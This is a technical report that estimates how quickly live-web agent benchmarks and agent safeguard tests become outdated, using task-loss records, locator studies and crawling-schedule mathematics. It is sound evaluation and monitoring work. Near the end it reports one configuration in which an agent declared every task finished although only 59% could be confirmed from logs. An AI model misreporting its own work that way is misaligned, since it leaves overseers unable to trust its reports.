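| Browser Use | 55 | 89% |
| Operator | Unknown | 87% |

Most of these evaluations were done within about a year of WebVoyager's release. Losing 55 tasks in one year would imply a half-life of about eight years, while losing three would imply about 150 years. The websites were the same, so nearly all of this difference comes from the teams' judgement about which tasks to count as lost.

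Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks from the open-source agent's test set, labelling them "impossible". Akkil and colleagues object that many were just difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its success rate on the full set would have been 81%, compared with 89% without them. Several of these critics work at Emergence AI, which develops the rival Agent-E, so they aren't neutral either.

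Later results give each side some support. Microsoft's count of about 48 impossible tasks is close to 55, though similar totals don't prove that both teams removed the same tasks. But when Pham-Dinh's team ran one agent on all 643 tasks, the automatic judge accepted its answers on 17 of the 107 tasks the team had removed. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, because automatic judges disagree with people on 20 to 40% of WebVoyager results. A few dozen tasks were probably impossible by 2025, but nobody has shown how many of them had ever been possible.

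Some teams also rewrote tasks. Akkil's team reports that Skyvern changed a search for a "five-star" cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars. Such a task remains in the set and appears to have survived, although it is now easier.

### The half-lives compared

The table covers the records that give both a loss and an elapsed time.

| Task set | Tasks | Time | Lost | What counted as a loss | Half-life |
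|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, Pan and colleagues | 780 | 1 year | 96 | Task no longer applied | 5.3 years |
| Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues | 650 | 1.8 years | 47% | Invalid, or reference steps outdated | 2 years |
| Mind2Web-Live | 542 (probably) | 3 months | 18 | Expired, or recorded steps changed | 5 years |
| Online-Mind2Web, to November 2025 | 300 | 7 months | 36 | Invalid or behind a captcha | 3.2 years |
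| Online-Mind2Web, to January 2026 | 300 | 2 months | 10 | Updated by the maintainers | 3.4 years |
| WebVoyager, Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 643 | 2.7 years | 107 | Impossible, blocked or outdated text | 10 years |
| WebVoyager, counting moved dates | 643 | 2.7 years | 171 | As above, or date had passed | 6 years |

A task that uses public pages and specifies no dates will most plausibly go out of date in two to five years. Two years is the better estimate for a test that relies on an exact sequence of steps, and five for one that only needs the task to remain possible.

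### Dates, data, steps and features

Expiry is easiest to predict when a task contains a fixed date. One WebVoyager task asked for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, so it expired in the month the set came out. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates, about 12% of the set.

Newer benchmarks have repeated the mistake. Microsoft reports that many dates in WebTailBench, its set of 609 tasks, expired in November 2025. It published a refreshed version on 12 May 2026. Anyone who ran the original version in the six months between would have counted many impossible tasks as agent failures. Microsoft doesn't say how many tasks expired, so we can't calculate a half-life. A half-life would be of little use anyway, because testers can tell from the date in a task when it will expire.

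Moving a task's date keeps it usable but can change its difficulty. Many booking sites have a calendar that the agent must click through month by month, so a stay next month takes fewer clicks than one next year. According to Akkil's team, one group of evaluators added eight months to every date, and many others didn't explain what they had done. The team's own version of WebVoyager uses relative dates, so the Bali stay always begins 20 days after the test.

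Changed data causes a different problem, because the task still runs but the stored answer is wrong. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent built for a competition on WebRetriever, a benchmark that asks for facts from live websites. In 13 of the benchmark's 100 public tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. For example, one might give a gas's warming effect over 100 years and the other over 20. WebRetriever appeared in July 2026, and Han submitted the agent about two months later. If all 13 answers had gone out of date in that time, the half-life would be ten months. The true half-life is probably longer, because a mismatched definition is wrong from the start and the benchmark's makers must have collected the answers before publishing them.

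Data can change far more often than the means of reaching it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, measured this on tool servers, which let an agent query a database or service directly without using a web page. They repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs and compared the new results with the old:

| Result of a completed call | Share of 938 calls |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 33% |
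| Different | 67% |
| Failed because the interface had changed or the data had vanished | 0.4% |

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the team couldn't identify. If all of these failures were permanent, the share of broken calls would rise to 26%. Developer tools returned the same result in 90% of calls, compared with 19% for science and health tools. Kamiński's team doesn't give the time between recording and replay, so a half-life can't be calculated from these figures. The figures also don't transfer directly to websites, because companies design tool interfaces for programs and have a reason to keep them stable. But they suggest that a test that compares answers will go out of date much faster than one that checks whether the agent took the right action.

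When a website changes the steps in a task, a test can give the wrong result even if the agent does everything right. Pan's team scores an agent at "key nodes", the pages or inputs that every successful route must include. A task to find adventure films on a review site might have three: opening the list of upcoming films, then choosing the genre and sorting by popularity in either order. Where possible, the team identifies key nodes by web address rather than element path, because addresses survive more layout changes. The recorded steps still changed in eleven tasks within three months, and someone had to record them again.

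When a website removes a feature, tasks that depend on it cannot be recorded again. If a shop closes its gift registry, for example, the tester has to replace any task that uses it with a new one. Pan's team deleted its seven expired tasks. Xue's team promised to replace such tasks with others of similar difficulty, on the same website if possible, so that old and new scores remain comparable.

### When websites block the agent

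A website can work for people but block agents. WebVoyager was meant to exclude sites with captchas, but Akkil's team found that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now use systems that sometimes show a captcha or deny access. In two full runs by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, 93% of the attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting such a check, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. Blocking therefore made the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks largely unusable but had little effect on the rest of the task set.

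The same team dropped nine sites from Online-Mind2Web, which accounted for 20 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, because at least half of the attempts on each site ended at a captcha or similar barrier. Xue's team had already excluded sites with strong bot protection in 2025, so these nine had either tightened their checks since then or treated Pham-Dinh's network differently. Four of them were shopping sites: Google Shopping, Target, CVS and Uniqlo. Microsoft names airlines, retailers and ticket sellers among the WebTailBench sites that block an ordinary automated browser, and recommends running the tests through a commercial service that hosts browser sessions.

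Sites where an agent can spend money seem especially likely to block it, which makes purchases harder to test. But blocking isn't necessarily permanent, and it depends on the tester's network as much as on the site. Han couldn't reach 16 of the 100 WebRetriever sites, but a tester in another country might reach most of those 16. A half-life that includes blocked tasks means little unless the tester records where the test ran and with which browser.

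Testers can also cause the blocking themselves. Pham-Dinh's team noticed more frequent checks as more requests came from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web it waited two minutes between attempts on the same site. In an early run by Kamiński's team, nine out of ten replays on Wikipedia failed because the team had sent too many requests at once. After that, both teams avoided parallel visits to the same site or server. Without such limits, a tester who doubles the number of test cases may mistake the extra blocking for faster website decay.

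Teams also score these failures differently. The evaluations of Agent-E counted a captcha as a failed task, while many other teams don't report how they handled captchas. Akkil's version of the benchmark allows a person to solve the captcha and lets the tester retry a task after a temporary outage, but not after the agent makes a mistake. Microsoft similarly allows up to five retries for browser errors, but none after the agent completes an attempt and gets it wrong. Such rules help testers avoid mistaking a bad connection for an expired task.

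### Where the reported losses mislead

Most of the half-lives describe tasks that researchers chose because they were likely to last. Pan's team excluded tasks involving dates, logins, personal information or irreversible actions. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, went further for KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic and turn the results into slides, spreadsheets or documents. They looked for tasks whose information is available on several websites and doesn't depend on the date. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean the half-lives leave out some of the fastest causes of expiry.

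The update log of Online-Mind2Web also misses failures that users don't report. The 36 updates in November 2025 followed user complaints, so a task may have been broken since May without anyone reporting it. Users are most likely to complain when no agent can complete a task. They have less reason to notice that a task has become easier, or that agents now reach the goal differently.

Repairs can also hide how many tasks have gone out of date. Microsoft changed the dates in about 50 WebVoyager tasks and kept them in the set, so the count of 48 impossible tasks doesn't include them. Measuring how long the original tasks lasted would require counting both groups, or about 98 tasks.

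Other errors make decay look faster than it is. Some tasks were faulty from the beginning, and the first team to recheck a set may blame changes to the website. For example, one WebVoyager task says to "book" a hotel when the agent was probably only meant to find one. An evaluator who notices this two years later could easily record the task as expired. Pan's team separated out 142 tasks that were unclear or hard to score, but not every team does this.

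The choice of starting date has a similar effect. The half-lives above count from each set's release, but people wrote the tasks earlier. If the average Mind2Web task was recorded six months before the release, the 96 expired tasks would imply a half-life of about eight years instead of 5.3.

An ordinary task probably goes out of date faster than most of the table suggests. The faulty tasks and early starting dates could lengthen a half-life by perhaps half, but a task set with many dates, current prices or protected shopping sites could lose much of its value within months.

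### Replay and repair

Checking hundreds of tasks by hand takes a long time, so several teams replay recorded visits. For each step, Pan's team stores the type of action and the element's path, value and position on the screen. A program later repeats the steps on the live site, matches the stored elements to those on the page and reports any it can't find. A person then repairs the task. This took about half as much human work per task as creating the original record.

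A replay can fail even though the task is still possible, for example because a menu has moved. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle this for 2,524 tasks that depend on a user's browsing history. Before each round of testing, a program repeats several recorded visits for each task, without using a language model. If at least three still reach their final page, the task stays. Otherwise, a language model receives the full instructions, including the correct target, and tries to complete the task by any route. If the model fails, the team looks for a new target that fits the same task, such as another book in the same genre, and excludes the task if it can't find one.

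The two stages keep costs down because the language model processes only the doubtful cases. They also give separate figures for tasks whose steps have changed and tasks that are no longer possible, which most published records combine. The team publishes dated versions of the set with a list of the excluded tasks, so other researchers can tell whether a score changed because of the agent or the tasks.

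Replay doesn't detect every change. If a shop adds a "Buy now" button next to the one in the recording, the replay clicks the old button and reports success. It can also reach the right page after the answer on that page has changed. For tasks with a stored answer, Han recommends saving a dated screenshot. A later tester can then see whether the website has changed or the answer was wrong from the start.

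Repairing a task set can take a lot of work when its tasks are complex. Gill's team estimates that each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including writing the program that scores it. If a set of 110 such tasks, the size of KNOWS, had the same half-life as Online-Mind2Web, about 22 would expire in the first year, and replacing them would take 200 to 400 hours.

Tasks that change something on the website are also difficult to replay. Kamiński's team didn't replay calls to servers that can write data, because repeating a call could repeat its effects. In the imaginary shop, a replay that includes the last click buys another T-shirt, while one that stops before it can't show whether the final button still works as it did when the tester recorded the visit.

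## From website change to the half-life of a safeguard test

A live-web task shows whether an agent can still reach its goal. A safeguard test also records whether the agent stopped to ask the user along the way, and there is much less evidence on how long that result stays valid. A tester can still estimate its half-life from how often the site changes, what share of those changes affect something the safeguard reads, and what share of those alter its decision.

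### Multiplying the rates

Call the site's change rate λ, the share of changes that touch something the safeguard reads a, and the share of those that alter its decision b. The result of a test case then becomes invalid at the rate

λ × a × b

Suppose the imaginary T-shirt shop makes ten changes a month to the pages in a test case, one in 20 of those changes affects the labels or steps that the safeguard reads, and one in ten of those alters its decision. Changes that alter the decision then occur at a rate of 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 per month, which gives a half-life of about 14 months.

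Multiplying is justified by a property of Poisson processes called thinning. Each change leaves the decision alone with probability 1 − ab, so k independent changes all leave it alone with probability (1 − ab)^k. Weighting this by the Poisson probability of k changes and adding up over all k gives

S(t) = Σ [e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!] × (1 − ab)^k = e^(−λt) × e^(λt(1 − ab)) = e^(−λabt)

The changes that matter therefore also form a Poisson process, with a lower rate. In the example, the shop's pages have a half-life of about two days, and the test result has one 200 times as long.

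The definition of a change matters less here than it did for the crawls. If a tester counts every new advertisement as a change, λ rises and a falls in proportion, so their product stays the same. But both numbers have to come from the same definition. Taking λ from a crawl that compared checksums and a from a list of visible edits will give a half-life that is far too short.

### What breaks the formula

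Thinning assumes that each change has the same independent chance of altering the decision, but a redesign changes labels, paths and steps at once, so it is much more likely to alter the decision than an ordinary edit.

Suppose the shop also redesigns its pages every 18 months on average, and a redesign alters half the decisions. This adds 0.5/18 ≈ 0.028 per month to the rate, and the half-life falls from 14 months to nine. The curve for a single test case is still exponential. But a tester who estimated the rate by watching the shop for three months would have an 85% chance of seeing no redesign and would then report a half-life of 14 months. A redesign also affects all the test cases on that shop on the same day, so the validity of the whole test can drop suddenly.

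Small changes can also add up. A safeguard may still work when a button's label or position changes, but fail when both have changed. Then b rises over time, and validity falls slowly at first and faster later. But if a shop tries out a new checkout and then withdraws it, the old test result becomes valid again, and the formula underestimates validity.

The formula misses changes to what a page does when the page still looks the same. Suppose "Buy now" used to open the cart, and the shop changes it to charge a stored card immediately. The safeguard sees the same page and makes the same decision, which is now wrong. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines this kind of shift for classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. Because the inputs looked the same, they contained no signal that could correct the classifier. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift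 within 2,000 probes. The experiments didn't involve websites, but a tester who compares only the appearance of pages would have the same problem.

### How many changes touch what a safeguard reads

The best evidence for a comes from software testing. Developers test their websites with scripts that click through the pages, and each script needs a locator, such as an ID or an element path, to find the right button. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) cites an earlier finding that 74% of broken web tests break because a locator fails.

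Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, looked for the same 598 elements in old and new versions of 40 popular home pages. The versions were 12 to 60 months apart.

| How the script found the element | Elements lost |
|---|---|
| Full path from the top of the page | 79% |
| Path starting from an element with an ID | 59% |
| Robula+, which builds short, robust paths | 35% |
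| Similo, which compares 14 properties at once | 12% |

All four methods were tested on the same redesigns, so the differences come entirely from what each one reads. Assuming constant failure rates, the full path failed about 12 times as fast as Similo, since ln(0.21)/ln(0.88) ≈ 12. Two safeguards on the same shop's website could therefore have very different half-lives.

The gap between versions averaged about 34 months, which implies a half-life of 15 months for full paths. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) tracked 933 elements on 30 home pages from 2018 to 2023 and compared versions four months apart. On average, 45% of full paths broke in each four-month step, which implies a much shorter half-life of 4.6 months. The two results are compatible if fragile paths break within months and mostly durable ones are left after three years. Nass's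 team also accepted paths that were one element longer or shorter than the correct one, which makes its half-life somewhat longer.

In 19% of their comparisons, Kluge and Stocco found that the element's ID and ID-based path had stopped working as well. Their counts for each site can be grouped by kind:

| Home pages | Full path broke in four months | Half-life | All three locators broke | Half-life |
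|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five shops | 57% | 3.3 months | 24% | 10 months |
| Five social networks | 44% | 4.8 months | 32% | 7 months |
| Fidelity and PayPal | 24% | 10 months | 8% | 33 months |
| All 30 sites | 45% | 4.6 months | 19% | 13 months |

Companies build their pages in very different ways, which the averages don't show. On the home page of the US Postal Service, half the full paths broke in four months, but all three locators failed together in only three of 558 comparisons. A rule based on IDs would have worked very well there. On LinkedIn and Netflix, whenever the full path broke, the other locators broke too.

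These rates are probably too low for a safeguard rule, because the counts leave out elements that the site removed. They also come from home pages, which are mostly links and menus and don't include a payment form.

A broken locator can return the wrong element rather than none. In September 2022, one selector on Zoom's home page found the link for calling the company. By January 2023, after a redesign, the same selector found the "Support" link. A safeguard rule using that selector would have guarded "Support" and left the phone link unprotected, without any error message. Similo has a related weakness because it always returns the most similar element it can find. When Zoom changed the tag of its "Join" button, Similo returned "Sign Up Free".

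### How many of those changes alter the decision

An agent or classifier that rereads the page at each visit doesn't depend on a stored path. For such a safeguard, the important number is b. No one seems to have measured b directly, but several experiments show how agents respond when the interface changes and the task stays the same.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. Five imitate successive periods of web design, and the sixth is a plain modern version. All six have the same content and the same 231 goals, so differences in success between versions come from the interface. The average shop page has about four interactive elements in one version and 35 in another, and the fifth version of the news site hides the search field behind an icon.

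The success of one model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, depended on how it saw the page:

| What the model received | Lowest and highest success | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 20.4% to 27.8% | 7.4 points |
| Accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements) | 19.4% to 27.5% | 8.1 points |
| Screenshot with numbered labels on the elements | 2.6% to 21.4% | 18.8 points |

Each percentage comes from 103 test goals, each attempted three times. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce a spread of about six points between the six versions, so much of the difference in the first two rows may be noise. The spread for labelled screenshots is far too large to be explained by chance. A safeguard that works from screenshots may therefore be more sensitive to redesigns than one that reads text, though it would be less sensitive to an invisible container that breaks an element path.

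Training on a single version made the decline across versions steeper. After training on the oldest interface, the smaller Qwen-3 4B succeeded on 23.0% of goals there and on 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% in the next four versions. Without this training, it had scored 22.0% on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth. The training therefore raised success by one point on the oldest version and lowered it by nine on the fifth. A risk classifier trained on screenshots from one year could decline in the same way. The steady decline also suggests that b grows as changes accumulate. Training on five versions worked much better, with 29.7% success on the sixth, which the model had not seen.

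None of this gives a value for b. The versions span decades of web design, and the benchmark measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether safeguards stop them. Averages can also stay the same while individual results change. If a model succeeds on 24% of goals in each of two versions, these could be the same goals or entirely different ones, so anywhere from none to 48% of the results could have changed.

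In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) provide the closest evidence on real software updates. They let agents build up notes and procedures on version 15.7 of GitLab, a platform for software developers, then froze these notes and tried the same 180 tasks on versions 16.11 and 18.9. Frozen notes resemble a frozen safeguard because both contain assumptions about where buttons are and what they do.

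On version 18.9, an agent using one memory method completed 62 tasks with its old notes and 88 when it started without them. With another method, it completed 70 with old notes and 90 without. GitLab publishes a new version every month, so the notes were about 38 months old. Losing 22% to 30% of successes in that time implies a half-life of six to nine years. But the second method had already lost 10.6 percentage points on version 16.11, when the notes were about 16 months old, compared with 11.1 on version 18.9. Most of the loss evidently came early. GitLab 16 was the first of these versions with a major change to the interface, so a single redesign may explain much of it.

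The same researchers' own system did about as well using old procedures (111 successes) as starting afresh (110). It checks whether the page meets certain conditions before and after each step. If stored code no longer fits the page, the system falls back on plain-language instructions. A safeguard could similarly ask the user whenever it can't confirm that the page is still as expected. This would make b smaller for dangerous changes, but users would get more unnecessary questions.

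*StressWeb* (2026) suggests that changes to a page's meaning affect agents more than changes to its markup. On unaltered pages, 58.4% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, a sign that the agent was stuck. Changes to the markup raised this to only 61.7%, but changes to the meaning raised it to about 96%. Most markup edits probably have a small b for an agent that reads the page afresh.

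A new benchmark, *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), could measure b more directly. It has 87 variants of 25 tasks on imitation websites, and 82 of the variants change exactly one thing, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. *WebPageBench* defines a "sensitivity gap", the difference in success between the original tasks and their variants, but its published results don't separate the two groups. The benchmark would also need an addition before it could test safeguards, because it checks whether the required events happened but not in what order. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that asks before paying from one that asks afterwards.

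### Risk classifiers on unfamiliar sites

A complete redesign can make a familiar online shop look like a new one, so tests on unseen websites give a rough idea of how a classifier would cope with a redesign. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions include sending an email and deleting an account. The team trained several models on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

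| Test for the larger screenshot-based model | High-risk actions recognized |
|---|---|
| New actions on familiar sites | 83.2% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited sites | 86.0% |
| New kinds of site (social and entertainment) | 66.8% |

The model did slightly better on new sites than on familiar ones. This was probably chance, since the percentages imply only about 120 high-risk actions in each of these two tests. The model seems to do about as well on new sites of a familiar kind, but it does much worse on new kinds of site. By analogy, the classifier should usually still work if a shop moves its checkout button, but would be more likely to fail if the shop started to offer something quite different, such as loans or live auctions.

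These figures allow a rough calculation of b for a redesign. Let r be the share of high-risk actions that the classifier recognizes. If its successes and mistakes on the old design were unrelated to those on the new one, the two decisions would differ with probability

2r(1 − r) = 2 × 0.902 × 0.098 ≈ 0.18

In practice the decisions are probably related, because a "Delete account" button is obvious in either design. So 18% is probably somewhat high for a redesign that doesn't change the page's purpose. For a change as large as the move to a new kind of site, the same formula gives 44%.

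The errors that Zheng and colleagues describe show where small website changes could matter. The model tended to label a "Checkout" button as high-risk even where clicking it didn't yet place an order, apparently because it relied on the word rather than on what the button did. For the same reason, it could miss a button that places the order but has a harmless label such as "Continue".

A changed classifier decision doesn't always change the outcome of a test case. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested safeguards on separate actions and then on complete tasks. The best safeguard judged 79.9% of actions correctly but reduced the share of tasks that ended unsafely only from 37.8% to 33.3%. If a classifier prevents few accidents, it can get worse without much effect on task outcomes. Testers should therefore record the classifier's decisions as well as the final outcomes, or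 they could miss its decline.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have repeated a safeguard test on the same live websites. Ishmam and Marino call repeated tests on the live web "essentially, impractical", because meaningful changes take a long time, correct answers go out of date and captchas block the agent. These are serious problems for tests of skill. Safeguards are somewhat easier to test, because the agent should still ask before it places an order even if the price has changed. A company that runs an agent for years can also reasonably wait three months to repeat a test.

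The experiment would keep the agent and safeguard unchanged, with the same model, instructions and browser throughout. The tester would run every case twice on the first day, then run the cases again three months later from the same network. In purchase cases, the test software would block the final click and record whether the agent tried to make it without asking. The tester shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. In one configuration that Emelyanov and colleagues tested, the agent declared every task finished, but only 59% could be confirmed from the log.

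The second run on the first day measures noise, which a tester would otherwise mistake for the effect of website changes. El Hattami and colleagues took tasks that their agents had already completed and repeated each one three times on unchanged websites, with reworded instructions and different starting pages. Depending on the method, 8% to 28% of the tasks failed at least once.

Let d be the share of cases with different results in the two runs on the first day, and D the share that differ between the first run and the one three months later. If noise is equally common in all cases, the share c that has really changed follows from

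D = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)d

so c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

With d = 8% and D = 15%, c is about 8.3%, which gives a half-life of 24 months. Without the correction, the tester would calculate 13 months. With 300 independent cases, the 95% interval for the corrected half-life runs from about 13 months to seven years. Running each case five times at each date and using the majority result would reduce the noise, but only more cases on unrelated sites would reduce the rest of the uncertainty.

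To measure a and b separately, the tester could save the page at each visit and note whether anything had changed, whether the change affected something the safeguard reads, and whether the decision was different. The saved pages would also help detect accidental changes to the agent, since these would alter results even on old pages. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a similar combination for security benchmarks, with a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and a live set that keeps up with the real world.

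An easier first step would be to revisit the websites in the data set by Zheng and colleagues, which is public and includes page snapshots. Researchers could find the same actions on today's pages, label them again and run the same trained classifier on both versions. This would give a value of b for classifiers without requiring an agent to complete a purchase.

### Estimated half-lives

Until someone runs such an experiment, any half-life for a safeguard test is an estimate. Tests of exact-path rules go out of date quickly, because almost any change to the path stops the rule from working. For these rules, b is close to 1 and the half-life is roughly that of the path itself.

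Task survival sets an upper limit on how long a safeguard test stays valid, because the test depends on its tasks working. The test can easily become invalid sooner. An agent that no longer finds the old button can look for another way to buy the T-shirt, but a rule that guards the old button does nothing on the new route, so the task can still succeed after the safeguard has stopped working.

If tasks stop working and decisions change independently, the two rates add up, and so do the reciprocals of the half-lives:

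1/h = 1/h(task) + 1/h(decision)

For a shop, the earlier estimates put the half-life of a task at two to five years and the time between major redesigns at four months to two years. If a redesign alters 18% of a classifier's decisions, the half-life of the decisions is between 15 months and nearly eight years. The combined half-life is about nine months using the two shorter half-lives and three years using the two longer ones. These figures leave out small changes between redesigns, which makes them too long. They also count a redesign twice if it both breaks the task and changes the decision, which makes them too short.

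The table extends these estimates to other kinds of site. It assumes that the tester avoids fixed dates, leaves a margin around prices and uses test accounts where possible.

| Kind of site | Exact-path rule, estimated half-life | Safeguard that reads the page afresh, estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 2 to 4 months | 9 months to 3 years |
| Travel booking | 1 to 4 months | 6 months to 2 years |
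| Banks and payment services | 8 to 12 months | 1.5 to 5 years |
| Government forms | 4 to 12 months | 1 to 4 years, but often ending on a known date |
| Social media | 3 to 13 months | 9 months to 3 years |
| Mail and business software | 4 to 12 months | 1.5 to 5 years |

The exact-path estimates for shops, payment services and social media come from the home pages that Kluge and Stocco tracked. The other estimates in that column are guesses based on similar sites. In the last column, only the range for shops was calculated. Travel sites have a lower range because they run many experiments, and banks have a higher one because their home pages kept more of their paths. The GitLab results would support an even longer half-life for business software, but they cover only one product. The true values could well lie outside these ranges, especially for logged-in pages.

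A list of addresses doesn't fit either column, because it stays valid until a site moves or a new sensitive site appears.

### A test with mixed cases

Most safeguard tests will contain cases from several parts of this table. Suppose 20% of the cases have a half-life of two months, 50% have one of 12 months and 30% have one of 60 months. The first group could be path rules on shops, the second page-reading safeguards on shops, and the third transfers at banks that seldom change their websites. After t months, the expected validity is

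V(t) = 0.2 × 2^(−t/2) + 0.5 × 2^(−t/12) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/60)

| Time since the test | Expected validity | Extending the first quarter's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 78% |
| 6 months | 66% | 61% |
| 12 months | 51% | 37% |
| 24 months | 35% | 14% |

After a year, 51% of the test's cases are expected to still be valid. A tester who reran everything after three months and found 78% of the results unchanged might predict only 0.78^4 ≈ 37%, by assuming that the test loses 22% of its remaining valid cases every quarter. That prediction is too low because the fast cases, which make up a fifth of the test, account for 59% of the losses in the first quarter. After a year hardly any of them are still valid, and the slow cases make up half of the remaining valid cases.

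Averaging the half-lives leads to the opposite error. The average is 24.4 months, which would predict 71% validity after a year. The mixture's actual half-life is about 13 months, and its decline keeps slowing after that.

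## Choosing how often to retest

If a safeguard test has a half-life of one year, half of its results will be out of date after a year, so a tester should repeat it sooner. The retest interval is measured in half-lives and is usually a small fraction of one.

### From a half-life to an interval

If test cases become invalid at a constant rate λ, validity falls to a chosen share V after the time

T = −ln(V) / λ = log₂(1/V) × half-life

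For V = 95%, this is 0.074 half-lives, or 27 days if the half-life is one year. *Techniques for Optimizing Calibration Intervals* (Castrup and Johnson, 1994) gives much the same rule for the US Navy's test equipment, which is to recalibrate when the share of instruments still within their limits has fallen to a target.

Validity is higher than V for most of the cycle. Its average over a cycle of length T is

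(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula for a search engine's stored copies of web pages and called the result freshness. The table gives the intervals for a half-life of one year.

| Target | Validity never below the target | Validity on target on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 days | 11 days |
| 95% | 27 days | 54 days |
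| 90% | 55 days | 113 days |
| 80% | 118 days | 244 days |

Retesting at regular intervals works better than retesting equally often at irregular times, such as whenever someone is free. If the average interval equals the average time until a case becomes invalid, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas give an average validity of 63% with a fixed interval and 50% with retests at random times.

All these figures assume a constant rate, which is a poor fit for a test that mixes fast and slow cases. The example at the end of the previous section had a half-life of about 13 months, so the formula would allow 29 days before validity drops to 95%. It actually drops that far in 16 days because of the fast cases. The tester should retest those separately, every four or five days, and can then wait 39 days to retest the others.

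Assuming a constant failure rate can also make the interval too short. Castrup and Johnson fitted three curves to the same calibration records, with a target of 85%. The exponential curve, which assumes a constant rate, gave an interval of 102 days. The Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the rate rise or fall over time, suited the data and gave 373 days. Using the shorter interval would have more than tripled the Navy's calibration work for that instrument.

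### One failure among many sites

A validity of 95% sounds reassuring, but it is an average over all cases. Suppose an agent works on 50 independent sites and the test result for each has a half-life of five years. The chance that at least one result has become invalid within a month is

1 − 2^(−50/60) ≈ 44%

After three months, the chance that at least one of the 50 sites has failed is 82%. The group's half-life is only 1.2 months, because the time until the first failure is inversely proportional to the number of sites.

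Validity is still 98.9% at the end of that first month. It takes about four and a half months to fall to 95%, and by then the chance that at least one of the 50 sites has failed is 92%. Keeping the chance of any failure below 5% would mean retesting all 50 sites every 2.7 days.

For T-shirt orders, the average is probably the right thing to control, since a few wrong shirts are a nuisance the shop can fix. For bank transfers, one undetected failure could be expensive, and repeating the full test every few days is rarely practical. The developer also needs a smaller daily check, or a safeguard that asks the user before every transfer, however the page looks.

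If the 50 sites share ten checkout providers and only the providers' changes matter, the chance of any failure within a month falls to 11%. But each failure then affects five sites on average, so the expected number of failed sites stays about the same.

### Dividing retests among sites

Search engines have a similar problem, because a crawler can visit only a limited number of pages a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina show that visiting all pages equally often always gives a higher average freshness than visiting each page in proportion to how often it changes, unless all pages change at the same rate.

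They explain this with two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. If the crawler can make only one visit, a copy of the slower-changing page may stay correct for hours, while a copy of the other is soon out of date. In a simplified calculation, the visit keeps the copy current for an extra quarter of a day on the slower-changing page and an extra 1/36 of a day on the faster-changing one.

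The best policy can therefore be to never visit the fastest-changing pages. The table shows how to divide five visits a day among five pages. The first and third rows are Cho and Garcia-Molina's results, and the second applies their freshness formula, giving the fastest-changing page double weight.

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for the highest average freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
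| The same, if the fastest page counts double | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0 | 2.06 |
| Visits for the lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Age is the time since a stored copy went out of date, or zero if the copy is still correct. Unlike freshness, age distinguishes a copy that went out of date a minute ago from one that has been wrong for a year, so a schedule based on age can't drop any page entirely.

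A tester who maximized average validity on a tight budget might stop testing exact-path rules on shopping sites, which are the safeguards most likely to have failed. This is sometimes reasonable, because if a rule breaks every few weeks, the developer should replace it with a safeguard that reads the page afresh rather than keep retesting it. But the agent relies on the rule until the developer replaces it, so the tester shouldn't drop it just because it lowers the average.

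Weighting the cases by possible harm changes the schedule a great deal. In the table, doubling the weight of the fastest-changing page moves it from no visits to the most visits, while the page that changes four times a day drops to none. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* (2002) proposed a weighting of this kind that can minimize "embarrassment", meaning how often a user clicks a search result and finds that it is wrong.

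Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, solved the problem for any set of weights, assuming that the crawler visits at random times. If page i has weight μ_i and change rate Δ_i, its best visit rate is

√(μ_i Δ_i / Λ) − Δ_i

or zero if this is negative. The constant Λ is the same for all pages, and the crawler's total budget determines its value. A page gets no visits if μ_i/Δ_i is at or below Λ, so a page that changes quickly has to be important to stay in the schedule.

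For a safeguard test, a site's weight could be the number of times users run the agent on it each month, multiplied by the likely cost of a failure. A shop with 10,000 orders a month and $5 lost on each wrong one would have a weight of 50,000 and outrank a bank with 20 monthly transfers of $1,000 each, whose weight would be 20,000. This assumes that an unguarded agent makes mistakes equally often on both.

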